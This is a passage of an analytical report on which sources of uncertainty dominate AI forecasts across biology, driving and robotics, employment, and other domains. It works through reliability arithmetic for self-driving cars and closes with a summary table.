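#### Work by trained scientists

AI might help experts long before it can guide a beginner. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Their 95% intervals extend seven or eight points in each direction because there are only 20 tasks. The criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but equally good choice. Reilly and colleagues work for a company that created the test and invites partners, which is another reason to want an independent version.

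Laboratory experiments limit how quickly AI can learn from its mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots performed them. In six rounds over six months, the system tested over 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the previous best result. An AI system working on mathematics can attempt and check many proofs in one day.

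In the medium term, biological forecasts therefore depend on whether automated laboratories can shorten that cycle, and no long series of measurements shows how fast they are improving. Over longer periods, judgements about people matter more. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. The second figure is much less than five times the first, so forecasters evidently thought the risk also depended on things other than laboratory skill.

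### Driving and robotics

Driving is the clearest example of slow progress in METR's comparison. METR used Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars travelled between disengagements, when the self-driving system stops controlling the car. It converted these distances into times and estimated that the time between disengagements doubled about every 20 months.

METR assumed that the risk of a disengagement is the same in every minute. If the average time between disengagements is k minutes, a car completes a drive without one with probability p if the drive lasts

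k × ln(1/p) minutes

The drive length is 0.69k for p = 50% and 0.01k for p = 99%, which is 69 times shorter, or 6.1 doublings. At Tesla's rate of 20 months per doubling, moving from 50% to 99% reliability on drives of the same length takes about ten years. It would take two years at four months per doubling, the rate in software. Requiring 99.9% reliability adds 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years at Tesla's rate.

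The required reliability can therefore change a forecast for driving more than any plausible measurement error. Regulators, insurers and companies help decide what reliability is required, so the uncertainty is partly about definition and partly about human choice. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic, not from a study of how regulators behave. A disengagement does not always mean the car would have crashed, so these figures do not directly show the reliability needed for safe driving.

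For forecasts of the next year, the main uncertainty is how good self-driving cars are today. Owners may use Tesla's system mostly on roads they expect it to handle, which would make the results look too good. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, and METR is unsure how to interpret that. A forecast for self-driving cars based on Tesla may therefore not start from the leading company.

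There is even less evidence for robots in homes and factories. METR's comparison includes RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, but success in simulation does not show how often a real robot will drop something, need repair or injure someone. Cost is a separate obstacle, because even a reliable robot can be more expensive than a person. Long-term forecasts of robotics therefore depend on judgements about hardware and prices as well as AI.

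### Employment and adoption

Measures of AI ability are a poor guide to employment, partly because they omit many kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. It expects task horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

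Even estimates of current AI use depend heavily on wording. When the US Census Bureau changed its question from the use of AI in producing goods and services to its use in any business function, the measured share of businesses rose from about 10% to 18%. Joining the two series would show adoption jumping by 80% only because the question had become broader. Neither figure measures how much work AI does, since a company that uses it to draft one email can count the same as one that has automated a department.

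The evidence on jobs also includes findings that seem to conflict but can both be true. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers, while other studies find no spike in graduate unemployment. Suppose the exposed jobs would normally employ 15% of young graduates. A 19% shortfall then affects about 3% of young graduates. If two-thirds of those people take other work or continue studying, graduate unemployment rises by only one percentage point, which an ordinary change in the economy could hide.

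AI may not have caused the whole shortfall, because employers in exposed industries may also have cut hiring for other reasons. AI could also affect workers without changing the unemployment rate, which doesn't capture people who settle for a worse job. Near-term forecasts therefore depend first on which outcome the forecaster chooses and how statisticians measure it.

In the medium term, diffusion is probably the largest source of uncertainty, because employers have to decide which tasks to hand over to AI, reorganise the work and persuade customers to accept the result. The economists' survey supports this view, though it is only expert opinion. In the long term, disagreement about the economy and uncertainty about taxes, benefits and job guarantees both matter, and no data can yet show which will matter most.

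### What changes the order

In domains where work is easy to score automatically, training and testing are faster, so measurement error starts small but grows once models score near the test's maximum. Laboratory work in biology is harder to check, so measurement error can remain the largest source of uncertainty for years.

The faster a domain progresses, the sooner uncertainty about its growth rate causes more forecast error than uncertainty about its starting value. Suppose today's value is uncertain by half a doubling in every domain and the growth rate by 30%. In cybersecurity, with a doubling every 4.7 months, the growth rate becomes the larger source of error after about eight months. In driving, with a doubling every 20 months, this takes almost three years. The expected shift from measurement to scientific uncertainty can therefore happen in both domains, but at very different lead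 times.

Physical bottlenecks delay experiments and add conditions that software forecasts can ignore, such as materials, repairs and safety. They also affect forecasts for whole occupations. METR points out that the date of full automation depends on the last skills AI acquires. If a job requires both writing reports and moving patients, faster progress in writing does not bring forward when AI can do the whole job.

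How soon people's choices affect a forecast depends on how many people control access. A few companies can withhold a cyber model tomorrow, and one regulator can stop a fleet of driverless cars. Millions of employers decide whether to adopt AI at work, so many of their individual differences average out. But they respond to the same prices, laws and fashions, so adoption can still move in an unexpected direction even when no single employer has much influence.

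The table gives the leading source of uncertainty for each domain. "Measured" means observed results support the ranking, though not always strongly, and "judgement" means the ranking rests mainly on reasoning or surveys.

| Domain | Near term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Measurement error and rate of progress, about equal (measured) | Rate of progress (measured) | Whether AI research compounds, and human choices (judgement) |
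| Mathematics | Rate of progress until a test fills, then measurement error (measured) | Rate of progress on open problems (judgement) | Which results count as important (judgement) |
| Cybersecurity | Rate of progress and measurement error for ability (measured); access for public use (judgement) | Rate of progress (judgement) | Defences and access (judgement) |
| Biology | Measurement error (measured) | Measurement error and the speed of laboratory work (judgement) | Diffusion and human choices (judgement) |
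| Driving and robotics | Measurement error (measured) | Required reliability (judgement) | Hardware, cost and regulation (judgement) |
| Employment and adoption | Definitions and measurement error (measured) | Diffusion (judgement) | Diffusion and policy (judgement) |
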